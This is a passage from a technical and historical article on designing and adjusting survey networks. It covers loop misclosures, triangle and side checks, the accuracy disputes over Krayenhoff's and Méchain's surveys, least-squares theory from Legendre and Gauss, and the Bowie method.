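Repeating the measurement from A to D would reduce the sum of the three variances from 1.75σ² to 1.46σ², slightly below the 1.5σ² that the new diagonal gives. But the repeat would leave B with a variance of 0.615σ², so the diagonal is better for limiting the largest variance. The diagonal is also better if the crew cares equally about all six height differences between the four points, because it reduces the sum of their variances from 4σ² to 3σ², while the repeat reduces it only to 3.46σ².

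Rosa and Harman (2025), in *Laplacian Network Optimization via Information Functions*, compare such criteria for networks in general. The most common criteria minimise the total variance, the volume of the joint region of uncertainty, or the variance of the worst-determined combination of values. A planner can choose several links by adding the best one at a time, but the resulting set may not be the best. Rosa and Harman improve the set by exchanging chosen links for others, using a formula like the one above to test each exchange quickly.

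The same choice arises in recent studies that rank AI models, since each comparison of two models gives a noisy indication of the difference in their quality. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) uses human votes on 30 language models to compare two designs with 1,650 comparisons each. One repeats comparisons within groups of three models, while the other spreads them across the whole set. The paper evaluates each design by its algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, which is high when the worst-determined combination has a low variance. The algebraic connectivity was 8 for the grouped design and 95 for the spread-out one.

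A few links beyond the minimum needed to connect a network may capture most of the benefit. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) varies the number of different pairs compared while keeping the total number of comparisons constant. With just enough pairs to connect all the models and no loops, the ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the ranking from the full design, and with modestly more pairs the correlation rose above 0.8. These correlations measure agreement with another estimate, not with known true values.

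A mesh is less important where every point can be compared directly with the anchor. Suppose there are ten unknown values and 110 equally accurate measurements to allocate. Measuring each value against the anchor 11 times gives it a variance of σ²/11. Measuring all 55 pairs twice, including those with the anchor, gives the same variance. But the second design halves the variance of the differences between unknown values, and it has loops that can reveal errors.

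All these figures assume that the planner chooses the links in advance. If earlier answers determine which pairs to compare next, the estimates no longer have the distribution that the formula assumes, as *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) points out.

### Another anchor or another relation

The best place for an anchor on a chain is usually somewhere between the ends. The table gives the largest variance anywhere on a levelling line of 60 steps, with the anchors treated as exact.

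| Layout | Largest variance (σ²) |
|---|---|
| One anchor at an end | 60 |
| One anchor in the middle | 30 |
| An anchor at each end | 15 |
| Two anchors, each ten steps from an end | 10 |
| One anchor at an end and a measurement joining the two ends | 15.2 |

In the last layout, the line bends round until its far end is one step from the anchor. Measuring one more height difference, between these two points, then limits error almost as well as a second anchor at the far end would.

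Adding a relation is sometimes better than adding an anchor. Suppose two lines of 30 steps start at the same anchor and end at neighbouring points P and Q. The variance is 30σ² at each end and 60σ² for the difference between them. An exact anchor at P removes the error there and reduces the variance of the difference to 30σ², but the variance at Q stays at 30σ². Measuring from P to Q instead reduces the variance to 15.2σ² at each end and to just under σ² for the difference. The total variance over all 60 points is nearly the same, at 615σ² with the anchor and 620σ² with the relation. The relation is therefore better for the worst point and for making neighbouring lines agree, but the anchor is better if P matters most.

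Additional anchors reduce random error less in a mesh than in a chain. Shortening the distance to an anchor from 100 steps to 10 cuts the variance from 100σ² to 10σ² in a chain, but only from 1.98σ² to 1.25σ² in a square grid. Barooah and Hespanha suggest that a single anchor may be enough in a three-dimensional mesh. There are other reasons to add anchors, however. Lapinski and Makowski (2025) found that surveyors can detect a displaced connection point, one that ties an engineering survey to an existing network, only if they have enough such points and enough observations to them.

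Anchors also have errors. Rossi, Frasca and Fagnani (2017), in *Distributed Estimation from Relative and Absolute Measurements*, treat an imperfect anchor as another edge by joining it to an imaginary reference node with a resistor whose resistance equals the anchor's variance. They consider networks in which every point has its own rough absolute measurement. Suppose the absolute and relative measurements are equally accurate. If every pair of points is linked, the variance at each point falls towards zero as the network grows, and with 99 points it is 2 per cent of the variance of one absolute measurement. If the points form a ring, it never falls below 45 per cent, however large the ring. Relative measurements let points share the information in many poor anchors, but on a ring that information comes mostly from near neighbours.

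Chemists make a similar choice when they compute how strongly candidate drugs bind to a protein. Computing the difference between two similar molecules often gives a smaller statistical error than computing either value alone, and a few molecules with measured values can act as anchors. *Optimal measurement network of pairwise differences* (2019) shows that a network with such anchors has much lower overall errors than one without, and suggests minimising the total variance as a default when choosing which pairs to compute.

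### An error common to every edge

The benefits of a mesh depend on the errors on different edges being unrelated. Suppose the markings on the crew's levelling staffs are slightly too close together, so that every height difference reads 0.1 per cent too large. With no other errors, the five measurements in the example would be +5.005, +3.003, −2.002, −6.006 and +8.008 m. Both loops would close exactly, and every route would put C at 108.008 m, 8 mm too high.

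The same happens whenever the error on each edge is the difference between the values of some quantity f at its two ends, eᵢⱼ = fⱼ − fᵢ. The measurements are then identical to error-free measurements of heights x + f, so least squares returns x + f, apart from a constant fixed by the anchor, for any layout and weights. With the faulty staffs, f is 0.1 per cent of the height.

On a real survey, the systematic error can be much smaller and still dominate. NOAA gives the uncertainty of precise levelling as 0.7 mm for one kilometre, growing with the square root of the distance, which comes to 7 mm over a 100 km line. In a square grid with a levelled line along every kilometre, the random error at the same distance would be only about 1 mm. If the far point is 1,000 m higher than the anchor and the staffs read 10 parts in a million too large, the systematic error is 10 mm for both the single line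 and the grid.

A second anchor at a different height would reveal the fault, because the measured climb between the two anchors would be too large. Levelling some lines with staffs of a different calibration could also reveal it, because loops measured with both sets of staffs would generally fail to close.

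## Checking closures before adjusting

Misclosures show how well the measurements agree. An adjustment removes them by correcting the measurements until every closure holds exactly, so surveyors check the misclosures first, starting at single stations and moving on to triangles, rings of triangles and whole loops.

### Angles around a point

The angles an observer measures between neighbouring targets all the way round the horizon should add up to 360°. Wilhelm Schickhart, a professor at Tübingen who surveyed Württemberg from 1624, made this check on a hill near Reutlingen. Jordan reproduces his seven angles, which add up to 360° 2′. Schickhart considered the 2′ excess negligible and thought the uneven horizon might have caused it.

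The horizon sum is good at catching blunders. The network diagram in a 1669 edition of Schickhart's book shows one of these angles as 16° 28′ instead of 18° 28′, which would make the sum 358° 2′.

The sum of the angles around a station is much less useful for measuring accuracy. If the observer aims too far to the right at one target, the angle on one side of it grows and the angle on the other side shrinks by the same amount, so the sum stays the same. The angles also still add up to 360° if the instrument stands 5 cm away from the station mark, but the direction to a target 10 km away can be wrong by a second of arc. Jordan compared Schickhart's directions with coordinates from the later Württemberg survey and found errors of up to 5.7 minutes, with a typical error of about 4 minutes, although some of this comes from doubt about the exact points Schickhart sighted.

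Some observers read the direction to every target from one common zero and subtract to get the angles. These angles automatically add up to 360°, so their sum can reveal errors only if the observer sights the first target again at the end. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who surveyed Hanover in the 1820s, pointed this out in the 1826 supplement to his theory of least squares.

### Triangle sums

On the curved Earth, the misclosure of a triangle is

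w = A + B + C − 180° − ε

where ε is the spherical excess. It amounts to one second for every 198 km² of area, according to Nieuwenkamp, in *Krayenhoff, Cornelis Rudolphus Theodorus*. A surveyor who ignored the excess would find a misclosure of about 8 seconds in a perfect triangle with 60 km sides.

The sum of a triangle's angles shows an error in any one of them, but not which angle is wrong. A neighbouring triangle can help locate the error. If an observer at A aims 5 seconds to one side of B, and AB is a side of two triangles, one triangle's misclosure rises by 5 seconds and the other's falls by 5. Errors that cancel within a triangle do not change its sum, so this check misses them.

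If the three errors are independent and each has standard uncertainty σ, their variances add, so w has variance 3σ². Averaging w² over n triangles and dividing by 3 therefore gives an estimate of σ²:

m = √(Σw² / 3n)

The international geodetic association adopted this formula at Nice in 1887 as a quick way to compare surveys, after the Italian general Ferrero proposed it. Jordan adds that the relative uncertainty of m is about 0.707/√n, or 27 per cent for seven triangles and 7 per cent for a hundred.

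Jordan gets an angle error of about 1.05 seconds for Delambre and Méchain's chain. He also lists misclosures for 464 triangles of the British survey, and their average of 3.05 seconds corresponds to an angle error of about 2.2 seconds. The 43 triangles of the French expedition to Ecuador give 3.65 seconds, and the largest misclosure is 13 seconds. Misclosures this small are hard to reconcile with Dracup's estimate that the expedition's angles were accurate to 20 or 30 seconds, because random errors of 25 seconds would cause typical misclosures of 43 seconds. Either Dracup was too pessimistic or the published angles close better than the original measurements did.

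A quadrilateral with both diagonals contains four overlapping triangles, but the misclosure of the fourth follows from the other three. The 1887 conference still recommended using all four, so that nobody could influence the result by choosing among them, and Jordan gives the four together the weight of three. Counting dependent checks as independent can make a survey look more accurate than it is. In 1827 Rosenberger adjusted the French triangulation in Lapland using 24 conditions, six of which followed from the others. His result is equivalent to a standard angle error of about 8.9 seconds. Hansen avoided the duplication in 1831 and got 10.99 seconds.

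### The same side by two routes

Suppose six triangles surround a central point O, with outer points P₁ to P₆. In the triangle OP₁P₂, let α₁ be the angle at P₁ and β₁ the angle at P₂. The sine rule gives

OP₂ = OP₁ sin α₁ / sin β₁

The next triangle gives OP₃ from OP₂, and the sixth leads back to OP₁, which must come out at its original length. The angles must therefore satisfy

sin α₁ sin α₂ … sin α₆ = sin β₁ sin β₂ … sin β₆

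Surveyors call this a side equation. The starting length cancels, so the equation needs no baseline but also cannot reveal an error in scale.

A side equation can reveal errors that cancel in every triangle. Suppose all six triangles are equilateral, and the observer at each outer point aims one second too far to the same side when sighting O. At each outer point, one angle is then a second too large and the other a second too small. Every triangle contains one angle of each kind, so its angles still add up correctly, as do the angles at O. But when OP₁ is recomputed through the six triangles, all twelve errors change its length in the same direction, giving a relative error of 12 × cot 60° × 4.85 × 10⁻⁶, or 34 parts in a million. With random errors of one second, the typical difference would be only about 10 parts in a million.

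The sensitivity of this check to an error in an angle depends on the angle's cotangent. An error of one second changes the sine of a 20° angle by 13 parts in a million, but the sine of an 80° angle by less than one. A side equation can therefore miss a fairly large error in an angle close to 90°.

Nieuwenkamp credits Cornelis Krayenhoff, the Dutch general who triangulated the Netherlands between 1802 and 1811, with introducing this rule into geodesy. Krayenhoff had found the proposition in a geometry book by Lazare Carnot.

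### Position and direction

A chain of triangles that runs around a region and returns to its first side should reproduce that side's length, direction and position. The position is a useful check on angles because an angle blunder rotates every later point about the station where it occurred. In a square loop with sides of 100 km, a 10-second blunder at the first corner after the start moves the end point by 4.8 m, and the same blunder at the opposite corner moves it by 6.9 m. The shift is at right angles to the line from the faulty station to the end point, which helps the surveyor find that station. An error in the length of one side shifts the end point parallel to that side.

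Some errors do not affect the closure. A scale error common to every length only changes the size of the loop, and an error common to every direction only rotates it.

Surveyors can detect such a turn with an astronomical azimuth, the bearing of a line from north determined from the sun or stars. To measure an azimuth, Krayenhoff timed the sun as it crossed the vertical plane through his line of sight. A second azimuth farther along a chain reveals any twist that has built up through the triangles. With angle errors of one second, a direction carried through 25 triangles has a standard uncertainty of about 4 seconds. An azimuth check does not reveal an error in scale or a shift of the whole network.

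The comparison also has an error of its own. The observer levels the instrument by gravity, and nearby mountains can pull the plumb line aside. Gauss recognised this effect in disagreements between latitude differences computed from triangles and those observed from the stars, as Wietzke (1927), in *Carl Friedrich Gauß' Beziehungen zu Bremen*, explains. For azimuths, surveyors can correct it if they also observe the longitude:

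geodetic azimuth = astronomical azimuth − (astronomical longitude − geodetic longitude) × sin(latitude)

Geodetic values here refer to the network's reference surface. At latitude 50°, a difference of 10 seconds between astronomical and geodetic longitude changes the azimuth by 7.7 seconds, more than the error expected from 25 good triangles. Surveyors call a station where they observe both astronomical longitude and azimuth a Laplace station. Dutch geodesists measured several for the readjustment of the European network after the Second World War, according to Teunissen (2016), in *Astronomy, Geodesy and the Netherlands Geodetic Commission*.

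### Nine Dutch triangles

Gauss's 1826 supplement includes an example from Krayenhoff's network, with nine triangles and 27 angles. Jordan lists their misclosures, in seconds:

−3.958, +0.722, −0.753, +2.355, −1.201, −0.461, +2.596, +0.043, −0.616

The squares add up to 31.08, so m = √(31.08/27) = 1.07 seconds. By this measure, Krayenhoff's angles were about as good as those of Delambre and Méchain.

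The network also has two horizon sums and two side equations, which makes 13 conditions in all. Gauss corrected the angles by least squares to satisfy all of them, and the squares of his corrections add up to 97.88. Dividing by 13 and taking the square root gives an angle error of 2.74 seconds, two and a half times the first estimate.

Most of the total sum of squared corrections comes from the horizon sums and side equations. Closing the triangles alone would take a third of each misclosure from each angle, and the squares of those corrections would add up to 10.36. With nine triangles, this gives an estimated angle error of √(10.36/9), or 1.07 seconds. The other four conditions account for the remaining 87.53, which gives an estimate of √(87.53/4), or 4.7 seconds. If all the errors were random and independent, a gap this large would occur in about one network in 5,000.

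Triangles can close well in a network that fits badly because each triangle sum tests only one combination of three angles. The nine sums test nine independent combinations of the 27 angles, and the horizon sums and side equations test four more. The remaining 14 describe the shape of the network, which takes 2 × 9 − 4 = 14 independent values for nine stations. Errors like those in the ring example, where each triangle has one angle too large and another too small, show up only in the horizon sums and side equations. An observer who prefers readings that make the triangles close can produce the same pattern.

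The triangle formula does not always give too low a figure. Jordan's handbook has both estimates for several surveys:

| Survey | Angle error from triangle sums (″) | Angle error from full adjustment (″) |
|---|---|---|
| Krayenhoff's nine triangles | 1.07 | 2.74 |
| Five stations of Gauss's Hanover survey | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| City of Hanover | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| French survey in Lapland | 13.50 | 10.99 |

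Only the Dutch network has a large gap. Jordan does not explain it, but says it may be connected with circumstances that Gaede, a Prussian officer, described in an 1885 series of articles on Gauss's surveying.

Krayenhoff had corrected the angles himself before least squares was in general use. The squares of his corrections add up to 341.42, which gives 5.12 seconds by the same calculation. This figure reflects his method more than his observations, because least squares finds the smallest possible sum and any other corrections that satisfy the same conditions have a larger one. Satisfying the conditions one at a time is also awkward. In the procedure described in *The Adjustment of Triangulation*, the surveyor first corrects each triangle to 180° and then corrects the angles at the central point to 360°. The triangles then no longer sum to 180°, so the surveyor has to correct the outer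 angles again.

### The dispute over Krayenhoff

Gauss's opinion of Krayenhoff's Dutch survey seems to have fallen. In February 1823, when he hoped to connect his own triangles to Krayenhoff's, he told a Hanoverian official that he had tested the Dutch measurements in many ways and found them made with exceptional care. In 1827 he examined them again while adjusting his own network of 51 triangles. Wietzke writes that this reassured Gauss about his own direction errors, which reached 1.3 seconds, and concludes that Krayenhoff's measurements had been too inaccurate.

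In 1861 the Netherlands was invited to join a project to link the triangulations of central Europe. The project accepted older surveys if they were accurate enough. The Delft lecturer L. Cohen Stuart studied Krayenhoff's data from 1862 to 1864 and decided that they were not accurate enough, so the government approved a new triangulation. Van der Schraaf (1975) recounts in *De toetreding van Nederland tot de Middeneuropese Graadmeting* that J. D. van der Plaats later criticised this judgement in a Dutch surveying journal, and that the national triangulation commission rejected his criticism in the same journal in 1892.

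Nieuwenkamp sides with Krayenhoff, arguing that Gauss unfairly presented the two triangles with the largest errors, out of 162, as representative, and that Dutch critics then followed Gauss. This does not fit the 1826 example, which has nine triangles, six of them with misclosures of about 1.2 seconds or less. Choosing triangles that closed badly would also have raised the estimate of 1.07 seconds, but the problem is in the other four conditions.

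The nine triangles may still be a poor sample. They lie in the north of the country, around Dokkum and Oosterwolde, and the astronomer Wilhelm Olbers considered Krayenhoff's northern triangles less accurate than his southern ones.

Nieuwenkamp's better evidence comes from 52 sides that Krayenhoff calculated by two routes. The two results agreed to within 20 parts in a million for 29 sides and differed by more than 50 for only five. If the differences follow a normal distribution, these counts imply a standard deviation of 26 to 30 parts in a million. For routes around a ring of six equilateral triangles, that corresponds to an angle error of about 3 seconds. The real triangles were less regular, and the error would be larger if Krayenhoff had already corrected the angles to make the sides agree. Even so, the estimate is close to the 2.74 seconds from Gauss's adjustment. Krayenhoff's admirers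 and critics may have disagreed less about his accuracy than about how much accuracy was enough. An error of 3 seconds was respectable for a national map in 1811 but too large for a scientific survey in the 1860s.

If Krayenhoff chose or altered observations to make his triangles close, we would expect small triangle misclosures alongside large misclosures elsewhere. A pointing bias could produce the same pattern, so the closures alone are not enough to tell which happened or to accuse him. Historians can compare what he measured with what he published, because a manuscript record of his observations survives at Leiden University with 18 volumes of calculations.

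### Méchain's concealed discrepancy

Méchain concealed a failed check, a three-second disagreement between his Barcelona latitudes. According to *Nothing is as Practicable as a Sound Theory! Really?*, a review in The American Surveyor of Ken Alder's history of the metre, he died of malaria while trying to extend the chain to the Balearic Islands, which he hoped would resolve the discrepancy. After his death, Delambre established that the altered figures had not corrupted the triangulation, and he published the original data.

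Twenty-five years after Méchain's death, Nicollet, a pupil of Laplace, used these data to look for the cause. An observer can find the latitude from a star's declination, its angular distance from the celestial equator, and its zenith distance, its angle from the point directly overhead:

latitude = declination + zenith distance (star south of the zenith)

latitude = declination − zenith distance (star between the zenith and the pole)

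If the instrument makes every zenith distance one second too large, southern stars give a latitude one second too high and northern stars one second too low. Their average is correct, and half the difference between them is the instrument's error. Méchain had observed stars both north and south of the zenith. Nicollet found a systematic error of this kind and attributed it to wear in the instrument's axis, whereas Solarić and Solarić emphasized the bending of starlight in the air more.

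Delambre had observed only southern stars at Dunkirk and Paris, so the same instrument fault would have shifted all his latitudes in the same direction without making them disagree. Méchain's results looked worse because his observations included a check that Delambre's did not. The discrepancy was the evidence needed to find the fault and correct the latitude. By hiding it, Méchain made the latitude look more certain than it was and kept others from looking for the cause while he was alive.

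Gauss kept inconvenient observations. His journal for 19 July 1823 has two readings of the same tower in the city of Hanover that differ by two minutes, with a note that the instrument's stand had evidently moved. In 1824 he found a better route for his triangles after measuring several stations on the old one. He told the Bremen senate that he would not have measured those stations had he known of the new route, but that the measurements, once made, must not be suppressed and had to contribute to the result.

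### Checks that choose the data

A misclosure measures accuracy only if the observer did not use it to choose which measurements to keep. Suppose an observer's angles have random errors of 3 seconds, and the observer rejects every set of three angles with a misclosure above 3 seconds. About 44 per cent of the sets remain. The triangle formula gives an angle error of 0.98 seconds for these sets, but the true figure is 2.5 seconds, because the observer has rejected mostly sets whose errors add up and kept sets whose errors largely cancel. Horizon sums and side equations would still give an angle error of 3 seconds once the triangles had been closed, because this selection does not affect the combinations of angles that they test.

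Measuring an angle repeatedly until its triangle closes has much the same effect. The number of repetitions does not matter in itself. According to the Prussian general Schreiber, whom Jordan quotes, Gauss's records show that he measured at each station until he thought he had measured every angle enough. The triangle sum remains a fair test if the observer decides when to stop without knowing the misclosure.

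Surveyors have to remove blunders, and a misclosure of a whole degree is a good reason to measure a triangle again. Rejecting a measurement does not bias the closure if the reason is unrelated to the result, such as fog or a knocked tripod. If the misclosure prompted the rejection, the surveyor can report both the old and new values and estimate accuracy from a check that was not used in that decision.

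The British survey's adjusters did not force the triangles to fit all the measured baselines, although doing so could have limited the build-up of error. Jordan notes that, because the measured and computed lengths had not been forced to agree, comparing them gave a good test of the angle measurements.

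## Adjusting the network by least squares

The four-point levelling network gives D a height of 106.00 m by way of C and 105.88 m directly from A. The crew could make the loops close by changing only the line from D to A, only the line from C to D, or all five lines a little. Least squares picks the corrections that minimize the sum of the squared residuals, each multiplied by the weight of its measurement. The crew can calculate these corrections from equations for the unknown heights or from the misclosures, with the same result.

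### Observation equations

In the first method, every measurement gets one equation that expresses it in terms of the unknowns. For n measurements and u unknowns, the equations together are

y + v = Gx

Here y is the column of measured values, v the column of residuals and x the column of unknowns. G is a matrix of known coefficients with n rows and u columns. Constants such as the anchor's height go into y.

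The covariance matrix of the measurements, Σ, has their variances on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. The weight matrix is its inverse, P = Σ⁻¹. Least squares minimises vᵀPv, where ᵀ turns a column into a row. If the errors are uncorrelated, this is the sum of v²/σ² over all the measurements. Setting its derivative with respect to each unknown to zero gives u normal equations:

(GᵀPG)x̂ = GᵀPy

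The solution x̂ contains the adjusted values, and its covariance matrix is

V = (GᵀPG)⁻¹

For levelling, GᵀPG is the matrix L₀ used earlier to plan the network, so each variance on the diagonal of V is the effective resistance between a point and the anchor.

In the example, all five weights are equal and cancel. If B, C and D stand for the heights of those points, the normal equations are

2B − C = 102.00

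−B + 3C − D = 113.00

−C + 2D = 103.88

The first equation can be rearranged as B = ½[105.00 + (C − 3.00)], the average of the heights computed for B from A and from C. Every adjusted height is the average of the heights computed from its neighbours, so the crew can solve the equations by repeated averaging. If they start with B = 105, C = 108 and D = 106 m and update D, then C, then B, the first round gives D = 105.94, C = 107.98 and B = 104.99 m. After a second round, all three are within 5 mm of the final answer. Gauss sometimes solved his equations iteratively too, as he explained to his pupil Gerling in 1823 (Sheynin 2014, *C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*).

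Height differences are linear in the heights, but angles and distances are nonlinear in the coordinates. To adjust angles and distances, surveyors start from approximate coordinates, replace each nonlinear relation with its linear approximation there, and solve for small corrections. They repeat this from the improved coordinates until the corrections become negligible.

### Condition equations

The second method leaves out the unknowns. A network with redundancy r = n − u has r independent conditions that the adjusted measurements must satisfy:

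F(y + v) = c

F is a matrix with one row for each condition, and c contains constants, such as 180° for a plane triangle or zero for a levelling loop. The misclosures are w = Fy − c, so the residuals must satisfy Fv = −w. Gauss introduced one auxiliary number for each condition, which he called a correlate. The column of correlates, k, comes from r equations, and the residuals follow from it:

(FΣFᵀ)k = −w

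v = ΣFᵀk

The matrix FΣFᵀ is the covariance matrix of the misclosures. Correlates are Lagrange multipliers, the standard device for minimising a quantity subject to conditions. According to Sheynin, the German geodesist Friedrich Robert Helmert was the first to explain them this way, in 1872.

The covariance matrix of the adjusted measurements is

Σ − ΣFᵀ(FΣFᵀ)⁻¹FΣ

The formulas in UNSW's *Condition Method Least Squares* show that the part subtracted is the covariance matrix of the residuals. The variance of each measurement is therefore the sum of the variances of its adjusted value and its residual.

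Before computers, surveyors often chose the method with fewer equations to solve. *Adjustment theory* (Teunissen, 2024) works through a levelling network with nine measured differences and five unknown heights, which needs five normal equations or four conditions. Conditions are harder to set up because the surveyor has to find the right number of independent ones. It is easy to get this wrong, as Rosenberger did with the Lapland triangulation. Observation equations don't require this search, so they are easier to program.

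### The levelling network solved

The two loops give the conditions

AB + BC − AC = 0, with misclosure 0

AC + CD + DA = 0, with misclosure 0.12 m

Since all the variances are equal, we can set them to 1 when calculating the residuals. The equations for the correlates are then

3k₁ − k₂ = 0

−k₁ + 3k₂ = −0.12

Each 3 is the number of measurements in a loop. The −1 appears because the loops share the line AC and run along it in opposite directions. The solution is k₁ = −0.015 and k₂ = −0.045. The residual of a measurement in only one loop equals that loop's correlate, and the residual of AC is −k₁ + k₂ = −0.030.

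| From – to | Measured (m) | Residual (m) | Adjusted (m) | Error left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | +5.00 | −0.015 | +4.985 | −0.015 |
| B – C | +3.00 | −0.015 | +2.985 | −0.015 |
| C – D | −2.00 | −0.045 | −2.045 | −0.045 |
| D – A | −5.88 | −0.045 | −5.925 | +0.075 |
| A – C | +8.00 | −0.030 | +7.970 | −0.030 |

The adjusted heights are 104.985 m for B, 107.970 m for C and 105.925 m for D, which are too low by 1.5, 3.0 and 7.5 cm respectively. One bad measurement has moved all three heights, even the height of B, although both lines to B were free of error. The error in D is nearly five times the standard uncertainty of 1.6 cm calculated earlier from the layout.

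The adjustment also makes both loops close exactly, and every route to a point now gives the same height. This would happen whatever numbers the crew had entered, so the agreement is not evidence that the adjusted heights are correct.

The size of the corrections does provide evidence. The usual measure is chi-squared, the minimised sum vᵀPv:

χ² = 0.0054 / 0.0004 = 13.5

If the stated uncertainties are right, chi-squared should on average equal the redundancy, which is 2 here. With normally distributed errors, a value of 13.5 or more would occur in about one network in 850. Something is almost certainly wrong, but chi-squared does not show where. The residuals do not show it either, because the faulty line D–A has the same residual as the faultless line C–D.

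Dividing chi-squared by the redundancy gives 6.75. The measurements therefore disagree as if their standard uncertainty were √6.75 = 2.6 times the stated one, or 5.2 cm instead of 2 cm. Gauss introduced division by the redundancy, n − u, to replace an older formula that divided by n, and Sheynin reports that Gauss thought the "dignity of science" required the change. If the errors are normally distributed, the relative uncertainty of the variance estimated this way is √(2/r), where r is the redundancy. This is 39 per cent for the 13 conditions of Krayenhoff's nine triangles and 100 per cent for the levelling network, so the factor of 2.6 is very rough.

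### What the Gauss–Markov theorem guarantees

Suppose the observation equations are linear and correct, the errors average zero, and we know their covariance matrix Σ, at least up to a common factor. Least squares with P = Σ⁻¹ then gives the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate that is a weighted sum of the measurements. This result, the Gauss–Markov theorem, holds for every unknown and every linear combination of unknowns, such as the height difference between B and D. The errors don't have to follow a normal distribution, but if they do, the least-squares values also make the observed measurements most probable.

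The height of C shows why the theorem is true. The direct line from A gives an unbiased height of 108.00 m with variance σ². The least-squares height is

direct height + (w₁ − w₂)/4 = 108.00 − 0.03 = 107.97 m

where w₁ and w₂ are the misclosures of the two loops. The added term averages zero, so the estimate remains unbiased. Any two unbiased linear estimates of C differ by some combination of misclosures, and the least-squares estimate is the one whose error is uncorrelated with them. Moving away from it can therefore only add variance. Here the least-squares height has variance 0.5σ², and going back to the direct height adds another 0.5σ².

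The theorem describes how the method performs on average over many repetitions, but the crew has only one set of measurements. It also compares least squares only with other weighted sums whose weights are fixed. If blunders are likely, a method that gives less weight to measurements that fit badly may do better, but the theorem does not cover it because its weights depend on the measurements. The theorem also does not cover a systematic error in the staffs, because the errors then do not average to zero.

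### How the method arose

Astronomers and surveyors had more measurements than unknowns long before they agreed on how to combine them. Many used just enough measurements to find the unknowns and ignored the rest. In 1750 the Göttingen astronomer Tobias Mayer had 27 equations in three unknowns from his observations of the Moon. According to Teunissen, he sorted the equations into three groups of nine, added up each group and solved the three resulting equations. This used all the data, but the answer depended on the grouping.

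Roger Boscovich, a Jesuit who had surveyed an arc near Rome, wanted to find the size and flattening of the Earth from five arcs. Two arcs are enough for that, so he tried all ten pairs, but none of the results satisfied him. In 1757 he proposed choosing the values for which the residuals add up to zero and the sum of their absolute sizes is smallest. His procedure could handle only two unknowns, but minimising absolute sizes is less sensitive to a single bad measurement than minimising squares. Without the requirement that the residuals add up to zero, it would give the true heights of B and C in the levelling example. It would not determine the height of D, because any value between 105.88 and 106.00 m gives the same total.

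Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares in 1805, in an appendix to a work on the orbits of comets. The method's main practical advantage was that its equations were linear, so they could be solved for any number of unknowns. As an example, Legendre applied it to Delambre and Méchain's survey of the French meridian and obtained a flattening of 1/148 for the Earth, about twice the modern value of 1/298. He recognised that this was too large. The arc covered only about 10 degrees of latitude, too little to determine the flattening well, so he repeated the adjustment with the flattening fixed at the value accepted at the time.

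Gauss wrote in 1809 that he had used least squares since 1795. Legendre was offended and replied that only publication establishes priority. Sheynin sides with Gauss, saying that he had told several people about the method before 1805, including the astronomers Olbers and Bessel. Snow (2026), in *Adjustment Computations*, reports that evidence from geodetic surveys favours Gauss but does not settle the matter.

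Gauss did more than Legendre to justify the method. In 1809 he assumed that the mean of repeated measurements is their most probable value, deduced that errors follow what is now called the normal distribution, and derived least squares from that. In 1823 he showed, without assuming a particular distribution, that least squares gives the smallest variance, a result now called the Gauss–Markov theorem. Most users still preferred the 1809 argument, partly because the 1823 memoir was hard to read. Andrei Markov was among the mathematicians who later rejected the earlier argument in favour of the later one.

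Triangulation gave mathematicians good reason to develop the theory, because its results mattered to governments and nobody could check a long arc by measuring it directly. In *Troisième Supplément*, Laplace considered the 466 km arc from Perpignan to Formentera in the Balearic Islands, which rested on 26 triangles and a single baseline at one end. He wanted to know how probable it was that the error was below 40 or 50 m.

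In November 1823 Gauss told Bessel that he had adjusted 26 triangles of his Hanover survey without changing any of the 76 directions by as much as a second of arc. His 1826 supplement introduced the method of correlates for whole networks. In addition to Krayenhoff's nine triangles, he adjusted a group of five Hanover stations. He treated a northern side of 22,877.94 m as exact and calculated a southern side of 26,766.68 m, with a standard uncertainty of 0.12 m. Leaving out one station raised the uncertainty to 0.15 m, so a surveyor could use least squares to calculate how much an extra station improved the precision.

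Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel helped make such statements of accuracy normal practice. In 1816 he formally introduced the probable error, the size that half of all errors exceed, and in the 1830s he used least squares in his triangulation of East Prussia.

### The Bowie method

In another letter of 1823, which Jordan quotes, Gauss wished that someone would join all the surveys from Scotland to the Banat, and from Copenhagen to Formentera, into one system. The arithmetic made this difficult. The largest system Sheynin mentions Gauss solving had 55 normal equations. If every equation contains every unknown, the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of equations, so solving 3,000 would take about 160,000 times as long as solving 55.

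The US Coast and Geodetic Survey faced a system of that size in the 1920s. Adams (1930), in *The Bowie Method of Triangulation Adjustment*, explains that the agency had adjusted each new arc when it was finished. If the arc closed a loop, the agency held the older arcs fixed and put the loop's whole misclosure into the new one, so short new arcs absorbed errors that had built up over much longer ones. Adjusting the whole western half of the country at once would have taken more than 3,000 simultaneous equations.

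In 1924 William Bowie, who headed the agency's geodesy division, devised a way to avoid this, and Adams worked out the mathematics. The western network consisted of long arcs that crossed one another, with a total length of about 20,000 km. The method divided it into 42 sections that ran between 27 crossings, and proceeded in four steps:

1. At each crossing, the computers (who were people) adjusted a small junction figure. This fixed the length and direction of the lines from which the sections started, if possible from a measured base and a Laplace azimuth within the figure.
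2. They adjusted each section between its two junction figures, keeping those lengths and directions but ignoring whether the positions agreed. The result was a difference in latitude and a difference in longitude between the two ends.
3. They treated these differences as if they were direct measurements and adjusted them by least squares. One crossing, at Meade's Ranch in Kansas, stayed fixed.
4. They held the resulting positions of the crossings fixed and adjusted each section again to fit between them.

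By the third step, the thousands of equations had become 84 observations, 42 of latitude and 42 of longitude, with 26 unknowns in each set. Each set had the structure of a levelling network, with latitude or longitude in place of height. The two sets had the same coefficients, so one elimination served for both.

The method saved work by making several approximations. It adjusted latitude and longitude separately, although an error in the direction of an arc that runs north-east affects both. Adams had first considered equations that linked the two, but found no way to solve them with a reasonable amount of work. The method also fixed the lengths and directions at the crossings before it considered the loops, so the loop misclosures could hardly change them. Finally, it weighted each section in inverse proportion to its length, which the computers scaled roughly from a map, and ignored differences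 in the quality of the triangles.

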